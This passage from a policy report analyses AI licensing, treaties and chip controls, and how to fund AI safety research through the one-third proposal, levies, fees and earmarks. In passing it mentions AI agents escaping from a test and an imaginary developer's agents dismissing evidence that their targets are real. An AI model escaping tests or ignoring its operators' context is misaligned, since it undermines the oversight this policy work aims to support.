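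Most of this criticism is aimed at the bill's ban and pause, which stop work altogether, whereas a licence would delay it. Suppose American companies lead by eight months and their Chinese rivals progress at the same speed. If one 30-day review a year held up the next model, it would shorten that lead by about a month each year. But a theft of the weights could eliminate the whole lead. If the licence's security conditions cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20% to 10%, they would preserve an average of 0.8 months of the lead a year. Overall, in this example, a 30-day review would slightly shorten the American lead, a three-week review would slightly lengthen it, and a year's pause would eliminate it.

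Developers could also move abroad. Guha and colleagues think unlicensed development outside the United States would be especially hard to prevent. They note that governments found software exports so hard to track that they controlled hardware instead, and that companies then altered their products to avoid the controls. A frontier data centre is much harder to move than a program, since it needs scarce chips and large amounts of electricity. Congress could bar companies from selling a model in the United States unless they trained it under equivalent safeguards, just as foreign drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell there.

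That rule would not affect a foreign army or a company that sells only elsewhere. At the 2025 hearing, Brad Smith said that the race between the United States and China would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, told senators that countries that could not easily get American technology would take what was available, possibly from China. Their argument applies more to delays in releasing models and exporting chips than to a review before training, although a review that delayed training would also delay release.

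A race can also make common rules more valuable. Suppose two countries compete for a benefit worth 100 units. They share it equally if both race or both are careful, and otherwise the one that races gets all of it. Each country that races also adds a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost both countries 1,000 units. Racing therefore gains a country 50 units, whatever its rival does, and costs it 1,000p. With p at 4%, a country can expect these results:

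| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country is careful | 50 | −40 |
| The country races | 60 | −30 |

Each country does 10 units better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −30, although both could have had 50. A country that adopted strict rules alone would lose another 10 units, as ITIF fears, but an agreement that both could trust would make each country 80 units better off. If p is above 5%, a country does better to be careful even when its rival races.

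Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of the risk, which nobody has measured. ITIF's claim that acting alone would do nothing about the risks is too strong, because in this example one careful country halves the chance of catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 also involved American companies' models, which American rules could cover.

### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation for civilian AI that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met common standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised AI chips.

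The organisation would not have to inspect every training run, so it could be fairly small. But it might certify a country that had excellent laws but quietly exempted a favoured company from them. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a car or a shirt whether an uncertified model helped design it.

If China refused to join, members would have to give up a large part of their trade or make so many exceptions that the trade threat became ineffective. The United States could also refuse, since President Trump has already rejected global control of AI. The organisation would then have no authority over many of the leading developers.

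### An inspection agency and control of chips

Belfield would add inspections by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Government AI safety institutes would first test models together and agree on safeguards at international summits. The agency would later monitor countries' compliance and try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

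A separate agreement would allow the sale of advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and members would record every change of owner and audit some chips at random. Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at a few highly secure sites. This would end the race among the allies, but it would concentrate power even more than Howard feared.

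If a major state stayed out, members could still inspect one another, but they would not know whether the outsider was preparing a dangerous training run. If China refused, it would lose chip imports that American export controls already restrict, and would have more reason to develop its own chips. It would be worse if a country that makes or designs the best chips refused, because buyers could go there. The nuclear agreements that inspired the plan have had similar gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

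Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build. He also says his plans would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. If training costs keep falling, the agency could easily be set up too late to control the models that prompted it.

### A treaty that caps training runs

Governments could instead agree to forbid all training runs above a fixed size. Inspectors would not have to judge safety cases, but they would have to know where nearly all the chips were. A country with 20,000 undeclared A100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 26 weeks at their rated speed. To be sure of six months' warning, inspectors would have to find all but 20,000 of a country's chips, or all but a smaller number if the hidden chips were newer and faster. Members would also have to lower the cap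 as training methods improved, over the objections of governments whose companies were just below it.

A cap is more vulnerable than certification or inspection to a major state refusing to join. Certification and inspection would still make members' own industries safer, but a cap would hold back members' developers while the outsider's continued, and members would probably soon leave the treaty. A workable treaty would therefore take effect only when every state able to train frontier models had joined, and would release the others from the cap if one of them broke it.

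## The one-third proposal and what is spent on safety now

Even if governments never agree on licences or treaties, they could try to change how developers spend their money. The proposal to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety comes from two texts published within a week of each other in 2023. Their signatories did not ask for a law or explain how they arrived at one third.

### The texts of October 2023

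In a paper released on 24 October 2023, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" towards "ensuring safety and ethical use". Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the paper came out a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, the revised version published in *Science* in 2024, kept the request.

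Scientists from China, the United States, Britain and other countries also met that October, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Their joint statement, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), asked leading developers to make a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" to safety. It also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Six people signed both texts, including Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, so the shared figure is not evidence that two groups reached it independently.

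Both requests were for voluntary spending. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require registration of frontier systems and to hold developers legally accountable for foreseeable harm, but they only "call on" companies to spend the one-third share. The Ditchley group also recommended mandatory registration but asked only for a spending "commitment". A law that set a minimum share would therefore go further than either text.

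The texts also differ on what the money should fund. Bengio and colleagues include ethics, and their list of research problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect. The Ditchley statement mentions only safety when it addresses companies, and adds governance research for governments. A company that spent a tenth of its research budget on fairness could count that money under the October paper but probably not under the Ditchley statement. A government might have similar trouble counting spending on its own safety institute, which is neither academic nor non-profit in the usual sense.

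The only reason either text gives for the size of the share is that it is "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", as Bengio and colleagues put it in the October paper. The comparison is loose, because if all research were either safety or capability work, a third for safety would leave two thirds for capabilities. The two would be equal only if one third went to safety, one third to capabilities and one third to something else, such as designing products.

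Neither group estimated how much research it would take to control a frontier model, or how much harm an extra billion dollars might prevent. Their texts contain no argument for choosing 33% over 20% or 50%. The figure is best understood as a demand for a large change of priorities. Economists have since studied how much safety spending is worthwhile.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

Three months earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

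Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that amount. About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had prevented more ambitious work.

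OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In 2026, Tech Brew cited a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

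OpenAI later said that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company and that the company was still upholding it. That reading is generous, because the announcement introduced the 20% together with one team. But the wording was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%, and that it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

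The differences are large because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this was 100 units a year and the company's capacity then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth year.

| Reading of the promise | Units for safety in years 1 to 4 | Share of capacity in year 1 | Share of capacity in year 4 | Share over all four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
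| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Most of it at the end | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety would have received only about a twentieth of the computing power over the four years. On the last reading, giving safety 1% in the first year would have been consistent with the promise, and nobody outside the company could have said before 2027 that the promise was broken. Late spending is also worth less. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early reduces more of them.

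To avoid these faults, a legal minimum would have to apply to each year's actual spending and define the work that counts. Someone outside the company would also need to check the figures.

### Targets set since then

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the October paper, has since applied the fraction to computing power instead of money, telling CBS News in 2025 that AI companies should use "like a third" of theirs for safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported that he was sceptical about companies setting aside a third voluntarily but could see a way forward if all of them had to. He said that if one of the large companies left the race, the others would keep going.

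In 2026, IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed a conditional rule instead of a fixed share. The government would set risk thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a company's work exceeded a threshold, the company would have incentives to move resources into safety research or into serving customers and building new applications.

IFP's proposal would not impose a fixed quota on a company whose research seemed harmless. But it would let a company that crossed a threshold respond by selling more of its existing services, so crossing it might produce no extra safety research. Any extra money would also come only after officials had found a danger, although research often takes years to give results. A fixed share would fund research before then, but could fund more than is needed.

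### What one third would cost a company

Suppose a company spends $12 billion a year on research and development, including $0.6 billion on safety, a funding share of 5%. To reach one third without changing its total budget, it would have to raise safety spending to $4 billion and cut everything else from $11.4 billion to $8 billion, a reduction of about 30%.

If the company refuses to cut the other $11.4 billion, $4 billion for safety will not be enough, because each dollar it adds also increases the total. It has to keep adding money until safety research reaches $5.7 billion, which is a third of $17.1 billion. In general, if f is the required share and C is all other research spending, the safety budget S has to be

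S = fC / (1 − f).

The table applies the formula to the same company at several targets.

| Required share | Safety budget if the total stays at $12 billion | Cut to other research | Safety budget if other research stays at $11.4 billion | New total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.2 billion | 5% | $1.3 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 20% | $2.4 billion | 16% | $2.9 billion | $14.3 billion |
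| 25% | $3.0 billion | 21% | $3.8 billion | $15.2 billion |
| One third | $4.0 billion | 30% | $5.7 billion | $17.1 billion |
| One half | $6.0 billion | 47% | $11.4 billion | $22.8 billion |

With a 10% safety share, the company needs about the same amount of extra safety funding whether it cuts other research or finds new money. With a one-third share, it needs an extra $3.4 billion for safety if it cuts other research and $5.1 billion if it doesn't. A rule that sets only a percentage lets the company choose between the two.

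A fast-growing company could comply without cutting its other research. If its research budget doubled to $24 billion the next year, it could spend $8 billion on safety and $16 billion on other research, 40% more than before. Other research would still get 30% less than the $22.8 billion it would have received at the old share. Spending the $8 billion well might be harder, since the safety budget would have grown more than thirteenfold in a year. A gradual increase, say from 5% to 15% and then 25%, would give the company time to hire and train people.

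### What charities and governments spend

Charities provide the clearest current figures. The amounts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of grant-makers from the summer of 2026, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Public grants only for 2025 |
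| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in its reported total from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate from $130 million of grants announced so far and its plans for the year |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The middle of a planned range of $20–40 million for 2026 |
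| Smaller funders together | About $30 million | About $50 million | Announcements and informal estimates |

These numbers are rough, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. More than half of the 2026 total depends on Coefficient Giving's plans. Doubling Longview's figure for the first six months assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

The total also includes more than research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The priorities of Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, include liability laws and speed limits for AI. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, began as a training organisation. A law with a narrow definition of safety research would exclude many of these grants, though they may all be worthwhile. The OpenAI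 Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its money is not independent of the industry.

Even so, charitable funding has grown sharply. According to earlier estimates collected in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. These estimates cover different sets of funders, but the increase would still be more than tenfold after any plausible adjustment. But the whole $1.8 billion expected in 2026 is less than half of what the example company alone would need to spend under a one-third rule.

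Government spending is harder to add up, because public safety institutes combine research with testing and advice. Britain gave the task force that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. These were start-up budgets and do not measure what governments spend on safety now. University grants are also hard to count, because a project on reliable software may help make AI safer without having "AI safety" in its title.

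### What companies disclose

We know least about the largest budgets, those of the AI laboratories. CBS News asked the laboratories mentioned in its 2025 report how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption, so it is not evidence of how much laboratories actually devote to safety.

Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. If a third of that went to safety, safety would get about 24% of all the laboratory's computing, close to the AI Futures Project's minimum of 25%. The laboratory could reach that minimum fairly easily but still be far from the Project's plan, which would also reserve 70% of computing for outside customers, compared with the 27% at most that they get now.

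The accounts do not separate safety from other research. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same chip can test a model for deception and later train its successor, so an inspector could not measure the safety share by counting machines. Gan notes that a cloud company can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. To measure the safety share, the developer would have to label each job and an auditor would have to check the labels.

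The share devoted to safety also depends on whether it is measured in staff, computing power or money. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $1 million each, 20 of them in safety, and spends $1 billion on computing, of which the safety researchers get 2%. Safety then has 20% of the staff, 2% of the computing power and 3.6% of the money ($40 million out of $1.1 billion). A company could advertise the 20% figure while its safety researchers waited for chips, as safety researchers at OpenAI did.

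Counting chips without regard to their speed would be just as misleading. If a company gave its safety team 20% of its chips, but these were older and performed a quarter as many operations per hour as the rest, the team would get about 6% of the company's computing power. A rule should therefore count operations or cost.

Published papers are easier to count than spending, and for years people used them as a substitute. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University research project cited in the 2024 *Science* paper, found that about 2% of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. That period ended before most work on today's models began. A newer count would still miss much of companies' research, because they keep it private. It would also give a student's short paper the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips.

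### What counts as safety research

Spending is especially hard to classify as safety research when the work also makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly. Researchers interested in safety helped develop this method, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. If a company spends $100 million on human ratings, the same ratings may teach the model both to refuse to help a poisoner and to write the email a customer wanted, so there is no obvious way to divide the cost between safety and product development.

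A wide definition could let a company comply without doing anything new. For example, the company with the $12 billion budget might already pay for all the work in this table.

| Work | Yearly cost | Safety total if it counts this work too | Funding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling advanced models; tests for dangerous abilities | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion | 5% |
| Reducing bias; training models to refuse harmful requests | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | 10% |
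| Protecting weights and networks from theft | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion | 17% |
| Making models follow instructions and commit fewer errors | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 33% |

The company could defend each addition. Refusing harmful requests prevents some misuse, secure networks protect the weights, and a model that follows instructions is easier to control. But by the last row the company has reached one third without spending any more money. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy counts as safety research, because work can make a company safer without being research. Sam Altman was vague about the boundary too. According to Tech Brew, he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

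*Safetywashing* (2024) gives evidence that test results cannot easily show what counts as safety research. It compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many safety scores correlated closely with both capability and training computation. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores improve, and present ordinary progress as safety research, which the paper calls safetywashing.

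The finding concerns tests, so it does not show that any company has mislabelled its budget. Some of the improvement may also be real, since a more knowledgeable model might, for example, make fewer dangerous mistakes about medicines. But if every larger model brings an improvement anyway, companies do not need a reserved budget to produce it.

The study proposes limiting safety research to goals that researchers can measurably separate from general progress. Suppose a new version of a model is as capable as the old one, but attackers get past its safeguards in 10% of attempts instead of 30%. The research behind the new safeguards would count as safety research. If the new version were also much more capable, the company would first have to show that the extra capability did not explain the drop.

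This test would exclude much of the last row of the table, but it would also exclude some valuable work. Researchers trying to understand a model's inner workings may have nothing to measure for years. Training on human feedback might have failed the test too, because it made models more helpful as well as easier to steer. The test would give companies a reason to avoid methods that improve both safety and usefulness, even though customers are most likely to adopt those.

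Bengio and colleagues suggest a looser criterion when they write that greater capability alone is unlikely to solve some safety problems. Officials could list these problems, such as detecting deception or keeping control of a system that exploits weak supervision, and count research on them even if it has commercial uses. They would have to update the list as the science changed, and companies would lobby to add their existing projects to it. The AI Futures Project's requirement to publish code and results would discourage some of that, but would work less well for research on protecting weights or finding weaknesses in safeguards, where publication could help an attacker. An auditor with access to confidential projects would have to judge that research.

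## Dividing the cost between governments and companies

However precisely a law defines safety research, it also has to determine who pays for the research, who does it and who chooses the projects. These can be three different parties, though a company with its own safety team fills all three roles. When the United States funded research on the ethics of genetics, Congress provided the money, outside researchers did the work and a government institute chose among their proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025, that pools money from governments, companies and charities and gives it to researchers who work for none of them.

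### Equal percentages and equal amounts

Suppose that companies spend 90 units a year on AI research and development and governments spend 10. Here are four ways to share the cost of safety research:

| Rule | Companies pay | Governments pay | Governments' payment as a share of their AI research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reserves one third of its budget | 30 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Governments match the companies' 30 | 30 | 30 | 300% |
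| Each pays half of 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 167% |
| Companies pay all 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0% |

If the same one-third rule applies to governments and companies, companies would pay nine tenths of the cost of safety research, because they do nine tenths of AI research. If governments had to contribute as much as companies, they would spend three times their current AI research budget on safety alone. This is possible, because AI research is a tiny part of what a large country spends, but the money would have to come from other programmes, taxes or borrowing.

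Taxes can also shift part of the companies' share to the public. If American companies paid their 30 units out of profits that would otherwise face the 21% federal corporate tax, the government would lose 6.3 units of revenue. Adding the government's own 3.3 units, the public would bear 9.6 of the 33.3 units, or 29%. If the companies instead cut other deductible research, the government would lose no tax revenue.

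The externality argument favours charging companies, and the public-good argument favours using government money. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may belong to a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. If $1 billion of research prevented $5 billion of expected damage worldwide, a country facing 30% of the damage would avoid $1.5 billion of it and could sensibly pay for all the research. A country facing 3% would avoid only $150 million and would rather wait for others to pay.

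They also warn that shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. Companies should therefore pay, for example, to find out why their own agents escaped from a test. Governments have a stronger reason to fund methods of detecting deception that any developer could use.

### Eight instruments

Governments can raise or direct the money in at least eight ways. Any of them can fail to produce more research than would have happened without the rule.

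| Instrument | Who bears the cost | What an auditor checks | How it can produce no new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending mandate | The company's owners or customers | Project records and the definition of safety | The company relabels existing work |
| Levy on revenue or computation | The companies' owners or customers | Accounts or records of chip use | The government cuts its own grants by the same amount |
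| Licence fee | The applicant | Payments and the agency's accounts | The fee pays only for officials |
| Safety spending as a licence condition | The applicant | Receipts and results | The developer counts tests it already had to run |
| Earmark in a public budget | Taxpayers | The agency's list of grants | The agency reclassifies old grants |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Tax returns and project records | Companies claim for work they had already planned |
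| Matched grant | Taxpayers and the donor | Bank transfers and project reports | The donor counts a gift it had already planned |
| Computing power for outsiders | The company | Hours, chip speeds and actual use | The company offers slow chips or unusable credits |

### India's 2% rule

The best evidence on spending mandates comes from India. Since the fiscal year ending in March 2015, its Companies Act has required companies above certain sizes to spend at least 2% of their three-year average profit on social causes, such as schools and health. A company that spent less had to explain why. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared 55 of the largest companies in the year before the law took effect and the year after.

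| Companies | Share of profit before | Share of profit after | Total before (billion rupees) | Total after (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that had spent less than 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 10 that had spent 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

The low spenders added 8.5 billion rupees and the high spenders cut 3.4 billion, which cancelled 40% of the increase. Ten companies are a very small sample, and the law covered every large company, so the study had no unaffected companies for comparison. But spending bunched sharply at 2% after the law took effect, which ordinary fluctuations in company giving would not easily explain.

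Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that voluntary spenders cut back. Tantri's summary of that research, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (2023), reports that companies already spending more than 2% of profit cut their spending from 10.8% of profit to 3.6%, a fall of two thirds. High spenders not covered by the law also cut back, and relative to them the fall was about 30%, which is the better estimate of the law's effect. Total spending by companies still rose by 82%.

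The companies that cut their social spending increased their advertising by about the same amount. Tantri argues that voluntary giving had helped them stand out to customers and investors, and that it no longer did once the law made everyone give. An AI company that now advertises its safety work might respond in the same way.

Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2021), in *Regulation-induced CSR*, estimate that each million rupees companies spent on education, about $15,000 at the time, led to 49 more enrolled pupils and two more teachers. A mandate can therefore achieve results even when companies comply reluctantly. But inspectors would find it harder to measure advances in controlling AI models than to count pupils and teachers.

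Enforcement was weak. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of India's 100 largest companies still spent less than the required 2% of profit on social causes, according to Columbia Business School's *Forcing Firms to Do Good Could Have a Negative Impact*. As first enacted, the law set a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day of a violation and 1,000 for each further day, or 374,000 rupees over a year. A company with a profit of 50 million rupees had to spend 1 million, so ignoring the rule could cost it less than obeying, though the responsible officers also risked fines. An AI law could instead make a company pay any shortfall into a public research fund, plus a penalty.

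India's experience suggests that a low minimum and a high one carry different dangers. If a law required 5%, a laboratory that already spent 10% might cut its safety budget in half. If the law required one third, few if any laboratories could cut their safety budgets, but most would have a strong reason to relabel other work as safety research. India's rules exclude spending in the normal course of business. The same exclusion in an AI law would disqualify much of the work on making products follow instructions.

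Congress could also forbid a company to spend less on safety research than its own recent average. This would protect existing budgets, but companies that expected the rule would have a reason to keep their safety spending low until it took effect. Basing the average on the years before the bill was introduced would remove most of that incentive.

### Levies

Under a levy, companies pay, but others can choose the projects and do the research. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million each, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, selecting and paying outsiders to assess the companies' models.

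Their plan is voluntary and pays for assessments, which cost far less than a large research programme. A company with $20 billion of capital spending would contribute $10 million. The example company with the $12 billion research budget would have to spend $4 billion, 400 times as much, to reach a one-third funding share.

A compulsory levy could apply to revenue or to computation. A 2% levy on revenue would raise $3 billion from companies with combined sales of $150 billion. Officials could check the payments against audited accounts, though a company that sells many products would have to separate its AI revenue from the rest. A laboratory with no sales yet would pay nothing, even if it was preparing the world's largest training run.

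A levy on computation would reach that laboratory. At $1 for every 10^19 operations, Larkfield, the imaginary developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, would pay $30 million, or 7% of what it spends on renting chips. Ten such runs a year would raise only $300 million, so to fund a large programme, the levy would need a much higher rate or would have to cover the computation used to serve customers too. Receipts would also fall as training became more efficient. If Larkfield could train the same model with a third of the operations, it would pay $10 million for an equally dangerous model.

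American politicians have proposed much larger payments from AI companies, mostly for other purposes. Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. According to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026), the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and create a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says that the fund would spend 5% of its value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. At $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion a year. If Congress reserved 1% of that for safety research, the field would receive $3.5 billion a year, almost twice what charities expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

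Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund, proposed in September 2025, would also collect money from leading AI companies. Akin's *Sen. Kelly Unveils “AI for America” Plan* (2025) lists its purposes as training workers, improving energy and technology infrastructure, and promoting responsible deployment. Safety research might count as promoting responsible deployment, but it would compete for money with causes that many more voters support. A levy therefore needs a legal guarantee that the money goes to safety research. Even then, if a levy raised 5 units and the government cut its existing safety grants from 3.3 units to nothing, research would gain only 1.7 units. Congress could prevent this by requiring the government to maintain its earlier spending.

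### Licence fees and conditions

Fees work well for funding a regulator. A drug company applying to the FDA with clinical data will pay $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The agency expects about $1.5 billion from its prescription drug fees before adjustments. These fees help pay for reviewing medicines, and drug companies fund their trials separately.

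New York will soon charge AI developers on the same principle. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must register but do not need the state's approval for the model, and the fee covers only the cost of administering the law. Broadband Breakfast reports that charter fees would likewise fund the regulator in Jayapal's framework.

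Paying for research this way would be much harder. Suppose an agency employs 150 specialists at a total cost of $60 million and receives 20 applications a year. A fee of $3 million would cover its budget and add less than 1% to what Larkfield pays for chips. To raise another $3 billion for research, the agency would have to charge each applicant $150 million more, or 35% of Larkfield's chip bill. Fees that high would keep out smaller developers, and the research budget would fall sharply in any year with few applications.

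The FDA's fees also depend on a law that Congress must renew every five years. The current term ends in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A similar deadline would let Congress correct an AI agency's fees, but it would also give the licensed companies a regular chance to demand easier reviews in return for their support.

An agency could instead make safety research a condition of the licence. It might require Larkfield to spend $40 million investigating why its agents dismiss evidence that the computer systems they are attacking are real. This would direct money to a problem the developer understands best, and inspectors could examine the results before deciding on release. Larkfield might try to count security inspections and capability tests that the licence already required towards the $40 million, so the agency would have to list those separately.

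Such a condition should never replace a safety requirement. Otherwise Larkfield could offer to pay for more research in return for permission to release a model that had failed its tests, and the agency might accept because it wanted the money.

### Earmarks in public budgets

A legislature can protect a minority share of a research budget, as Congress does in the genetics programme. The National Human Genome Research Institute has funded work on ethical, legal and social questions since 1990, and Congress requires it to spend at least 5% of its outside research budget on this work. The set-aside was $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). One third of the same budget would have been about $157 million.

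The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 285s*, lets the institute's director go below 5% after certifying to Congress that too few proposals on ethics meet the requirements. An AI earmark would need a similar exception, especially if it started at one third, because an agency that had to spend the money by the end of the year might fund poor projects. But officials who preferred capability research could set unreasonably strict requirements and then report that nobody had met them. Letting the agency carry unspent money into the next year would be safer than letting it spend that money on something else.

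The United States also reserves research money for small businesses. Under a programme that Congress created in 1982, large federal research agencies first set aside 0.2% of their outside research budgets for these businesses. The share had grown to 3.2% by 2017, or $32 million for an agency with an outside research budget of $1 billion. The slow increase gave agencies and applicants decades to adjust.

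That set-aside is easier to audit than one for AI safety because it concerns who receives the money. An official can check whether a company has fewer than 500 employees, but needs expert judgement to tell whether a project makes AI models safer. An agency can also meet the small-business requirement by choosing smaller contractors, without changing its research topics. A safety earmark would require the agency to change those topics, which it could evade by relabelling existing projects.

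Both precedents involve shares far below a third. They show that a government can sustain a set-aside for decades, but give little evidence about what happens when a third of a research budget has to move to a new field.

### Tax credits and matched grants

A tax credit lets companies choose the research while taxpayers bear part of the cost. Suppose a company already spends $600 million a year on safety and the government offers a 20% credit on all safety spending. The government pays $120 million even if the company does nothing new. If the company raises its budget to $700 million, the government pays $140 million in return for $100 million of additional research. A credit on only the increase would cost $20 million.

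Even the cheaper version would encourage relabelling, and tax inspectors would need help from AI experts to detect it. A laboratory that made a loss would also get nothing from an ordinary credit, unless the government paid the credit in cash or let the laboratory use it in a later year. Tax credits are therefore a poor way to reach young laboratories with large research budgets and no profits.

With a matched grant, the government adds a fixed amount for every pound or dollar that a company gives to outside research. In the example with 100 units of AI research, governments could promise their 3.3 units on condition that companies gave the same amount, and outside researchers would receive 6.7 in total. The auditor can easily trace the money, but would find it harder to tell whether the company would have given it anyway.

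The Alignment Project resembles a matched grant but has no fixed ratio. In its first round it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes support it, as do Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and several charities. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant does not influence the selection process and lets the fund support more projects that experts have already reviewed.

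This arrangement keeps the donor from choosing projects, but it gives researchers little certainty about funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants in February 2026, with a second round expected to open that summer. By August, the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it still planned other academic grants. A university can hardly hire a research group for five years using a fund that may skip a year, so a levy with guaranteed receipts would be more useful for long projects.

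### Computing power for outside researchers

Money is of limited use to researchers who cannot get enough chips or study the strongest models. If Larkfield lent outsiders 1% of its 100,000 chips for a year, the loan would be worth $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. With a thousand modern chips working together, researchers could run experiments that few university groups could afford on their own.

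An auditor should count operations here too, and check whether researchers could really use the chips. Larkfield could offer them only at night, or cancel researchers' jobs whenever its own engineers were busy. Larkfield could also inflate its contribution by giving researchers credits to use a model over the internet. If the credits were worth $10 million at Larkfield's normal rates but cost it only $3 million to provide, the law should count $3 million. Such credits also don't give researchers access to the model's weights.

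The Alignment Project offers its researchers money, cloud computing and credits. A public body allocates this support, so a company cannot easily reserve it for friendly researchers.

### Research inside and outside the companies

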